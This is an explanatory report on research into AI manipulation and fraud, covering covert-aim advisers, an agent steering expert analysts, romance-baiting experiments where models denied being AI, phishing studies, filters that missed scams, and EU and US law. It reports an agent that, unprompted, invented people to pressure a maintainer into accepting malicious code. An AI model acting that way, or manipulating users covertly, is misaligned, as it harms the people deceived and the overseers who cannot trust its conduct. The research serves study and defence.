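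Most safety tests of this kind nevertheless examine only the model's output. Gausen lists the common methods in order of cost, starting with checks of whether a model refuses to influence someone, then automated conversations with a simulated user, then experts who try to provoke bad behaviour. None of these involves an ordinary person whose mind could change. Results from simulated users can also be misleading, since Gemini used more manipulative tactics with them than with real participants.

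A company that relied on tests counting manipulative tactics could train its model never to appeal to guilt or fear, and get a much better score without reducing the model's influence over people. Counting tactics is still worthwhile, because an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs them even if it fails, and because a company can run the tests before anyone uses the model. But the count doesn't estimate how many people the model would sway, and warnings shown during a chat would miss much of the manipulation if they depended on spotting these tactics.

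### Can models predict the change they cause?

Shen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict how much a person's rating would change, which the detectors couldn't do. They gave four models each finished conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o, which had conducted the conversations, did best.

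The predictions look much less impressive when measured in points. Participants moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, so always predicting no change would give an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, DeepSeek-V3.1's was 15.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 15.9 and Llama-3.1-70B's was 16.6. Predicting no change is a strong guess because the typical participant hardly moved, while a few moved a long way. The models could partly tell who had moved and in which direction, but they were poor at predicting how far.

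Adding the person's age, income, personality and values made little difference. It raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 and barely changed the others, which is consistent with the weak performance of digital twins. What someone says in a conversation seems to reveal more about where they will end up than a questionnaire does.

Predicting a change from a finished transcript is easier than planning that change. To steer someone, a model would need to predict which reply would work. But it wouldn't need to be right about each person, because predictions that are poor for an individual can still be useful over thousands of conversations. Picking replies by their predicted effect did make small models more persuasive.

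### Hidden aims without obvious tricks

A hidden aim can be enough to change people's preferences, according to a randomised trial that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in *PNAS* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how the 233 participants considered either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. The inferior options included a product that didn't exist, a subscription that was hard to leave and, in the emotional cases, avoidance or self-blame.

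Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. Another had secret instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. A third had the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics. All three had the participant's personality profile.

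The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people preferred an inferior option after neutral advice and 56% did after misaligned advice, the odds would rise about fivefold, from 0.25 to 1.27. The actual shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

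Adding the psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect, which agrees with DeepMind's policy results. But the trial had 233 people divided among three advisers, so it could easily have missed a modest increase.

Some participants suspected an ulterior motive without being prompted, but between 76% and 87% still called the misaligned advisers helpful. For the neutral adviser, the figure was 97.5% in the financial decisions but 87.2% in the emotional ones, barely higher than for one of the misaligned advisers. A company could therefore survey its users and see no sign in the ratings that its adviser was working against them.

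In the study by Shen and colleagues, a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the belief that served it. That is well below the figures from Sabour's trial. One reason may be that people's views on claims such as "Paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices" draw on years of experience, whereas participants in Sabour's trial had no settled view of the four products they had just read about.

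### Experts who didn't notice the agent's influence

People choosing a fitness tracker have little knowledge to protect them from manipulation. Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (27 October 2026) reports an experiment with 50 professional analysts who all had experience estimating cause and effect from data. The full paper is *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin.

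The analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. They had to estimate an advisory service's effect on the members of an invented farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or closing the service. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices they faced, each with two defensible answers. They had to decide whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost, whether to weight all farms equally or give bigger producers more weight, which of two statistical methods to use, and whether to assess the whole membership or only the farms that had enrolled.

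A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's secret instructions were to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so an option was chosen 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured its rival. Analysts who had already taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

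The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and chance could explain it. But the side the agent took on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned this calculation in advance, so it deserves less weight than the 86%. The result still makes sense, because choosing what to measure, how and on which farms largely determines the answer.

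Afterwards, 77% of the analysts justified their choices with at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Six guessed that the study was about AI's influence, but none suspected the coin flips (Wright, 2026, *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*).

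The analysts were not necessarily careless. When two answers are equally defensible, going along with a colleague saves time without making the decision worse. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no view yet. In 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years of experience or less, and none knew farming as a cooperative's own staff would.

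The agent was also useful. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. Telling analysts to avoid such agents would probably make their work worse. But while the agent improves the work that someone can check, it also decides questions whose answers nobody can check. A reviewer looking for errors won't find any there, because neither answer was wrong.

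### Which of these cases were manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues' four marks of manipulation are incentive, intent, covertness and harm. In all four studies, the researchers supplied the incentive and intent by writing an aim into the model's instructions. The adviser in Sabour's trial was told about points in its prompt but was not trained on them. The experiments therefore show what models can do for someone who wants to manipulate people. They don't show that models acquire such aims by themselves. The evidence for that comes from other research, such as the experiments on training with user feedback.

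The studies differ much more on the remaining two marks, and on whether the model bypassed people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness.

| Study | Covertness | Deception or exploited weakness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | The model hid its goal | Observed in some policy replies; not counted in finance or health | Assumed, since neither side of the choice was wrong and the products were invented |
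| Shen and colleagues | The model hid its incentive | Instructed, with spot checks by annotators | Assumed from the researchers' view of which beliefs are harmful |
| Sabour and colleagues | The adviser hid its aim, though some people suspected it | Instructed for one adviser, and likely whenever either recommended a product that didn't exist | Built into the options, but the choices were hypothetical |
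| Herdagdelen and colleagues | The agent hid that its view was assigned | None intended, since it argued honestly | None intended, since both answers were defensible |

Sabour's trial has the clearest case of manipulation. The adviser concealed that it was working against the user, and its advice led people to options that were worse for them by design. In DeepMind's study, the label fits many of the conversations in which the model was told to manipulate. It fits the other conversations less well. The goal was hidden, but most of the replies used none of the eight tactics and might have changed people's minds with good reasons.

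Anthropic's agent is a borderline case of manipulation. It gave the analysts honest arguments that they were well qualified to inspect and reject, which is persuasion in the narrow sense. But it didn't disclose why it was making those arguments and, as Herdagdelen and colleagues put it, its influence lay in "making the case for only one option". An analyst who learned that a coin flip had decided which view the agent argued for would surely have given more thought to the alternative, but might still have found the agent's argument good. The experiment didn't include a group that knew this, so we don't know how many analysts would have changed their answers.

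Outside the experiment, an agent usually has no side assigned by a coin flip and no secret instruction. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This consistent leaning would be hard to call manipulation if nobody built it in and nothing rewards it. But it could have larger effects, because if a hundred teams use the same agent and reach the same conclusion, they will appear to have confirmed one another's work. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should argue for each option or ask for the expert's view first.

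### Why researchers can't test the worst cases

Researchers are not allowed to have a model defraud volunteers or talk depressed ones out of treatment to test whether it can. Akbulut and colleagues used invented supplements and small bonuses for this reason, and Shen and colleagues left out self-harm, threats and anything illegal.

These limits could distort the results in either direction. Manipulation may look easier than it is because people have little reason to be careful when a choice has no real consequences, and because they may trust an adviser provided by a university or well-known company. But the studies also left out most of what a determined manipulator would use, such as weeks of growing affection, real desperation, or a victim chosen for being easy to exploit, which could make manipulation look harder than it is. DeepMind's study did not cover companionship or romance, which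 the romance-baiting experiment relied on.

Research ethics also makes it hard to find out whether the effects last. When a study deceives people, the researchers must explain the deception afterwards. DeepMind's participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to pass a quiz on it. Shen and colleagues told people exactly which incentive the model had been hiding. Both teams last measured beliefs straight after the conversation, before explaining the deception. A survey a month later would mostly have shown how well the explanation had worked.

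Researchers could postpone the explanation, but that would leave people misled about their health or savings for a month. Velez and colleagues were able to persuade people covertly for eight weeks because an opinion on basic income is unlikely to hurt anyone. Records of real conversations can cover months without researchers having to set up the harm. But they lack a control group and rarely show what a person believed before the chat or did afterwards.

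## Social engineering: fraud, impersonation and the extraction of secrets

Researchers can't let a model steal from volunteers, so evidence about AI and fraud comes from people who have worked in fraud, experiments with harmless requests, and police statistics. Criminals clearly use language models every day, but it is harder to establish how much more they steal as a result.

### Three stages and the abilities they need

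Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. The fraudster chooses a target, gains her trust and then makes a request. Most social engineering follows this order, though a fraudster who impersonates the target's boss by email relies on trust that already exists.

Fraudsters have to predict who is worth targeting. In the operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers write to large numbers of strangers and try to learn early on what each does for a living and whether they have ever invested. They drop people who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts. Digital twins are poor at predicting how one person differs from another, but a fraudster doesn't need much accuracy at this stage, because he can ask questions and a wrong guess wastes only a few messages.

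Gaining a target's trust takes memory and patience as well as imitation. The scammer has to write every day for weeks or months, keep an invented life story consistent and remember that the target's mother is ill. Passing a 15-minute Turing test shows only that a model can manage the beginning of such a relationship.

The request calls for persuasion or manipulation. Victims see invented profits on a fake investment platform, and can often withdraw a little real money at first. The fraudsters then press them to invest more, and charge made-up fees when they try to get their money out. Whoever does this has to notice hesitation and respond to it immediately. In the contest run by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than handing over a pension.

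### What insiders told researchers

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The scam companies operate from compounds with offices, dormitories, training courses and human resources departments, and managers threaten workers who miss their quotas. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

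In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages of the scam. They sent text messages and followed playbooks, work that a language model could plausibly take over. The other 13% managed the operation, handled victims in the final stage, laundered the money and ran the technology. The 87% figure describes only this division, though the paper's abstract applies it to scam labour in general. Other companies may organise the work differently.

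From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed in this period said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in text to improve its tone, translate it into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, or get a draft reply based on the chat so far. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models because they feared the Chinese government was watching. The operations also routinely used face-swapping on short video calls.

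Fewer than 35% of the insiders described anything closer to automation, such as models that wrote the opening messages or trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. The researchers heard of no operation that had fully automated the second stage, let alone a whole scam. They found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, so 34 out of 34 doesn't mean that every compound uses AI, but it makes it very likely that the practice is common.

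### A week of friendship with a machine

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could handle the second stage alone. For seven days, 22 participants, most of them from a university community, each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners. The participants believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. The human and the AI had similar invented identities and followed the same plan, which the researchers had adapted from scam playbooks and kept platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install it, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

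Participants also trusted the AI more. If people trusted both partners equally, a difference this large in the overall trust score would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. Its leads in reliability and on a scale designed for online trust were small enough to be due to chance. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI and praised it as a good listener. One described its company as "almost addictive".

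A few participants became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted this. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which is plausible, but it could also mean that participants would have noticed the clues earlier if they had had a reason to look.

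The difference in compliance is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because ten people installed the app the AI recommended and four installed the one the human partners recommended. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human partners' app also installed the AI's, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. If none of them did, the figure would be 18%. The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, which some people may simply have preferred.

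The human partners were also beginners, with six hours of training, and took part as one of their regular work duties. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. So the experiment shows that an AI can earn more trust than lightly trained people, but not that it can outdo professionals.

The study is also weak evidence about the first stage, because the researchers asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can ignore a stranger's message. The 46% figure isn't an estimate of how many people would hand over money, because installing an app takes a few seconds and a participant in a university study has good reason to think it's safe. Gressel and colleagues suggest that older or lonelier people might be easier to exploit than these volunteers, but the study included too few of them to test this.

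### Denials, and filters that found nothing wrong

Gressel and colleagues also gave the agent's instructions to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked each in five ways whether it was an AI. They repeated every question 20 times, and in all 300 cases the model kept up the human persona. AISI found with *RealityTest* that later models are not much more likely to admit they are AI when someone tells them to hide it.

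The researchers then tested three moderation filters, programs that check messages for harmful content. Ethics rules prevented them from sending real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering the first two stages of a romance-baiting scam. Experts on such scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism.

None of the filters identified any of the romance-baiting dialogues as scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but always for the wrong reason. In one case it classified friendly teasing about someone's awkwardness as harassment. In a comparison test, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of fake tax demands and 75.6% of online shopping scams. Those scams contain threats or odd requests for money, which don't appear in a romance-baiting conversation until the last stage, when a different person often takes over.

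The filters from OpenAI and Google failed to detect any kind of scam, but they look for abusive language, so the test was a rather hard one for them. All three filters also judged each message separately, but the evidence of this fraud is in how the relationship develops. Even a careful human reader might find nothing wrong in the first few days of messages, because an honest new friend would write much the same things.

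### Phishing

Phishing combines the three stages in a single message, in which the attacker poses as a trusted sender and asks the reader to click a link, enter a password or pay an invoice. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person. This used to take a lot of work because somebody had to research each target.

In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested whether language models could do the research and the writing. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email.

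| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Tailored by human experts | 54% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI did exactly as well as the human experts, though with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed quite a large difference between them. People often quote the first and third rows to show that AI makes phishing more than four times as effective, but the generic email differed from the others mainly in not being tailored, so that comparison mostly measures the effect of tailoring. The AI reduced the work involved by collecting accurate and useful information about 88% of the targets without human help, so a fraudster could send tailored emails to thousands of people. The experiment is dated, since the models it used are several generations old.

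In another test in 2025, Heiding and Reuters sent 108 older American volunteers phishing emails written by popular chatbots, and about 11% clicked. The emails addressed older people in general, not particular individuals, so it makes sense that the result is close to the 12% for generic emails in 2024. The volunteers and the messages differed too much between the two studies to say whether the newer models had improved.

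Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, has compared AI with its own human experts over a longer period, using simulated attacks on its customers' staff. In 2023 the AI's emails were 31% less effective than the experts', but by March 2025 they were 24% more effective. These figures are relative, so if the experts' emails fooled 4% of employees in 2025, the AI's fooled about 5%. Hoxhunt profits when companies worry about phishing, so its results warrant some caution, but testing employees during their working day is more realistic than testing volunteers in a study.

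An attack can also fail after the click. The reader may become suspicious of the page that opens, or the employer's security software may block it. None of these experiments measured how much money or information a real attacker would have obtained.

### Cloned voices and faces

A fraudster can also imitate someone the victim already trusts. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people short recordings of real speakers and AI clones of their voices. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60% of the time.

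In 2025, listeners could still usually recognise AI voice systems in longer conversations by their regular rhythm. But a scammer using one to impersonate a relative who has been in an accident may need it to speak for only a few seconds, over a bad line, to someone too frightened to notice the rhythm.

The best-known video fraud took place in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after joining a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The fraud worked because the story was plausible and the employee overcame his doubts when he recognised the faces. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the figures in advance from existing footage, so the fraud didn't need an AI that could hold a conversation.

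Other impersonators need to be convincing for much longer. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. These jobs give them access that an outsider would have to steal.

Imitating a private individual in writing takes more material. Wellyanto and colleagues gave their system ten years of one man's messages and had a person supervise every game, partly in case the system revealed a friend's name or other private details from the archive. A criminal with a stolen message archive would want those details to appear, because shared memories make an impersonation of an old friend believable.

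### How much of the loss is due to AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime, most of them in the United States. It recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than the year before. Investment fraud, which includes most romance-baiting, accounted for $6.57 billion. Fraud through hacked or imitated business email came to $2.77 billion, and more traditional romance fraud to $672 million. Phishing produced the most complaints but only $70 million in direct losses, partly because it is often the first step in another crime.

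These figures leave out victims who were too ashamed to report a fraud or didn't know where to report it. No one can work out AI's share of the losses from such totals, because the FBI sorted the 2024 losses by type of fraud, not by the tools criminals used, and victims seldom know whether a model wrote the messages they received.

Reported losses to investment fraud rose from $1.45 billion in 2021 to $3.31 billion in 2022, $4.57 billion in 2023 and $6.57 billion in 2024. The fastest growth, 128%, came in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November. According to the insiders, language models became the main tool for writing messages in 2024, when losses grew by 44%. So a very large fraud industry had developed without language models. AI may have contributed to its later growth, but the increase after 2022 does not prove this, because the industry was already expanding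 quickly.

### Getting people to give away secrets

Some fraudsters want information instead of money. A date of birth or a manager's name can be enough to get past a bank's security questions or make the next phishing email believable.

King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes an experiment in which 502 people talked to chatbots, some of which had secret instructions to collect personal details. The malicious chatbots obtained up to 12.5 times as much personal information as ordinary ones. The most effective responded with sympathy, told relatable stories and promised confidentiality instead of pressing people for details, and the participants hardly noticed any risk. William Seymour, one of the researchers, thinks people don't suspect an ulterior motive because chatbots are still new.

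Unlike these people, participants in a UK AI Security Institute study had a particular reason to keep information to themselves. Gausen said in a talk that 16,000 people played games in which they held secret information and had an incentive not to share it if their partner was an AI. She concluded that AI systems are "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but her talk gives no success rates for AI or human questioners, so the size of the advantage is unclear from it.

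The design also tests two abilities at once, seeming human and asking clever questions. A player who takes the AI for a person has no reason to withhold anything, so a model could win with either ability or both. The difference matters to a company worried about its passwords, because checking who is asking will protect the secret if the AI wins mainly by passing as human, but if it wins by piecing together harmless-looking answers, even a careful employee may reveal too much to someone entitled to ask questions.

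There is some evidence that models are good at this second kind of inference. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy at UT Austin, 2025) reports a test with The Chameleon, a board game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The others give clues to show each other that they know the word, while the chameleon pretends to know it and tries to work it out. AI chameleons guessed the word about 87% of the time. But all the players were language models, and those who knew the word gave away too much, so the 87% reflects bad secret-keeping as much as good guessing.

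People increasingly let AI assistants read their email and calendars, so a fraudster who can't get information out of a careful person may be able to get it from her assistant.

People are not much better than chance at telling when an AI is lying to them. In *RogueAI* (2026), a detective game, players questioned two AI agents, one truthful and one permitted to deceive, about an invented case and then chose which one to shut off. They identified the deceiver in 56.6% of 415 sessions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With that many sessions the difference probably isn't luck, but it is far too small to rely on, even though the players knew that one of the agents was deceiving them.

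### Does cheaper conversation make more people worth defrauding?

For a criminal, the case for automation is a simple calculation:

expected profit = success rate × payoff − cost per attempt

Suppose a month of chatting with one target costs a scam company $20 if a worker does it and $2 if a language model does, and that the two are equally convincing. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula works.

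| Target | Chance of paying | Amount paid | Profit at $20 per target | Profit at $2 per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy and trusting | 1% | $50,000 | $480 | $498 |
| Trusting, with few savings | 1% | $1,000 | −$10 | $8 |
| Wealthy and sceptical | 0.02% | $50,000 | −$10 | $8 |

Cheaper conversation adds less than 4% to the profit from the first group, whom the company would have targeted anyway. But it turns the other two groups, which contain far more people, from a loss into a profit. For someone with $1,000 to lose, the break-even success rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. A scam company now drops people who are poor or full of doubts because they waste its workers' time, but it would have little reason to drop anybody if a model did the talking.

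The argument assumes that conversation limits the number of victims. One reason to question this is that human conversation is already very cheap in the compounds. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour still cost less than paying for a model through its developer's interface.

A rough estimate shows how a human worker could cost less than an AI agent. An agent that processes 5,000 tokens of instructions and chat history before each of 50 daily replies in a chat will use 7.5 million tokens a month. At $3 per million, the 2025 price of the Claude model in the WhatsApp experiment, that comes to $22.50. A worker who costs the company $600 a month and handles 30 chats at once costs $20 per chat. Model prices have been falling, though, so the insiders' comparison from 2024 and 2025 may not hold for long.

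The final stage is a more lasting constraint. All the insiders said that senior specialists took over once a victim was ready to invest, because an error could waste weeks of work. If one in 20 trusting targets reaches a specialist, one in five of those pays, and the specialist's time costs $100 for each person they handle, the final stage adds an average of $5 to the cost of each trusting target. This cuts the profit from someone with few savings from $8 to $3.

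Specialists' time is an even bigger limit than cost. An hour spent on a wealthy victim brings in far more than an hour spent on a poor one, since the expected profit per victim at this stage is $9,900 for the wealthy and $100 for the poor. As long as specialists are scarce, a company that can automate conversation cheaply should use AI to find more wealthy victims. People with modest savings would become worthwhile targets in large numbers only if AI also took over the final stage, or if the company settled for a simpler request that needed no specialist.

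A scam company also has to launder what it steals. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals moved more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, so laundering has evidently not held the industry back much so far. People's attention may be a tighter limit. Most people ignore messages from strangers, and more will learn to do so if AI multiplies those messages. The success rate in the formula would then fall along with the cost.

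Tests of how much models help with the rest of a criminal operation have been less alarming. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested 14 models on long tasks based on real crimes and found that they gave little practical help with fraud. "Uncensored" models that anyone can download posed a higher risk than models behind a company's safeguards. These findings are compatible with the results on trust, because a model can give poor advice on running a fraud and still write very good messages for people who already know how to run one.

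Labour is still a bottleneck in another way, because thousands of workers need buildings, guards and the protection of local officials, and they make an operation visible to the police. A company that replaced them with software could work from anywhere, which might be worth more to it than lower costs. Gressel and colleagues expect pressure from law enforcement to speed up automation for this reason. They also warn that automation alone would not free the people now trapped in the compounds.

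Phishing often doesn't need a specialist to complete the fraud, as some other scams do, and its main expense used to be the research that AI now does. Cheaper labour therefore probably means more phishing targets.

### An agent that deceived without instructions

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an AI agent that tried to deceive someone without any person deciding that it should, unlike in the cases above. The institute was testing how well AI agents could solve a computer security challenge. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. One agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real, public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

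No one had told the agent to deceive anybody or told it not to, and the challenge was very difficult. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) argues that the models found loopholes in their rules without breaking them. The institute is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The maintainer was a real person, and stopped the attack after becoming suspicious of the code.

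## Laws, company rules and safeguards against AI manipulation

The fake engineer from Mumbai hid what he wanted, pretended to be human and spent a week making himself hard to refuse. A real fraudster would also have looked for someone rich or lonely. Lawmakers and companies can therefore address a system's aim, its pretence of being human, its tactics or the vulnerability of the person it talks to. The table applies each approach to cases from the experiments on attachment, manipulation and fraud.

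| Target | Example of a measure | What it could have prevented | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | Making an agent disclose whom it works for | Much of the influence of the adviser that earned points for steering people to bad options | An agent that favours one side although nobody told it to |
| Pretence of being human | A notice that the speaker is an AI | The week of friendship on WhatsApp, if the operator obeyed | Companion apps whose users know they are talking to software |
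| Tactics | A ban on guilt trips, or warnings about them | Companions that plead with users not to leave | An agent that argues honestly for only one option |
| Vulnerability | Special protection for children or older people | The phishing emails that popular chatbots wrote for older readers | A lonely 35-year-old |

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The broadest law on tactics is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits an AI practice only if all four of these conditions hold:

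1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

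The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how regulators should read these conditions. The ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". A system may have learned to manipulate from its training data or from rewards based on human feedback, a point for which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The guidelines also cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so an undisguised guilt trip can qualify.

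The third condition draws on consumer law. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that the technique was likely to change the behaviour of an average person in the group it affects. If a system tailors its messages to one person, the regulator can consider the likely effect on that person instead. Under the guidelines, even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. The rail company's assistant that recited real plane crashes might therefore meet the second and third conditions, but it would still be legal because taking the train does the traveller no significant harm.

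That last condition excludes most of what researchers have measured. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income would clearly not meet the condition. The European Commission also wants the ban read narrowly, because breaking it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

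### A scam and a companion app under the ban

A romance-baiting operation that used the WhatsApp agent to obtain someone's savings would meet all four conditions. The guidelines give similar examples, including a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone. The Act exempts personal use, but a fraudster who earns a regular income this way counts as a professional user. The ban adds little in such cases, because fraud was already a crime and a European regulator cannot easily fine an operation based in Myanmar. The ban could matter more to a company that supplies the software, because regulators would ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

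Companion apps are a harder case. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested arguably meet the first three conditions, but even the most effective one kept people for only about 80 extra seconds, which is not significant harm.

A regulator would have to argue from the cumulative effect. The guidelines allow this and include the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. The regulator would need evidence that the app's techniques, rather than something else in the user's life, were likely to cause the harm. The separation distress that Kirk and colleagues measured is not enough to show this.

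Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The harm must again be significant, but the system doesn't have to use a manipulative or deceptive technique. This provision fits scams aimed at older people with failing memory. Romance-baiting depends on loneliness, grief and infatuation, which are not on the list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the general ban on manipulative techniques can cover people with other vulnerabilities.

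It is too early to know how regulators will use either provision. In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, and that responsibility for enforcement was spread across many national bodies. The Forum dates the start of enforcement to August 2025, but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* dates it to August 2026.

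### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to design chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems so that people know from the first interaction that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate, but got no extra time to meet the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

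The Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a plain notice at the start of a chat, a permanent badge beside the text box or a spoken statement counts as disclosure under the guidelines. Calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions is not enough.

Such a notice beside its messages would have made it hard for the WhatsApp agent to pass as a man in Mumbai. But a label made no difference in the experiment on college fees by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, perhaps because people can judge an argument about fees without knowing who wrote it. A label should matter more in a friendship, where persuasion depends largely on who is speaking, though some people fall in love with companions they know to be software. Under the first set of guidelines, on Article 5, the ban can still apply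 where deceptive techniques distort behaviour despite a notice.

Under the newer guidelines, an AI agent that acts autonomously must disclose on whose behalf it is acting as well as that it is an AI, and repeat this at important steps such as when it asks for authorisation. This reveals more about the agent's aim than the AI label alone. Someone who learns that a shopping agent represents the seller, for example, has a reason to check its recommendations. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and knowing whom an agent represents doesn't reveal its instructions. The adviser in Sabour's trial could have named the company it worked for and still concealed its points system.

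### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

American states have concentrated on companion apps and suicide. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, the law requires a procedure for recognising suicidal thoughts and a notice, at the start of every interaction and every three hours after that, that the companion is not human.

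California followed with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must:

- disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service
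- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and by default remind them every three hours to take a break
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

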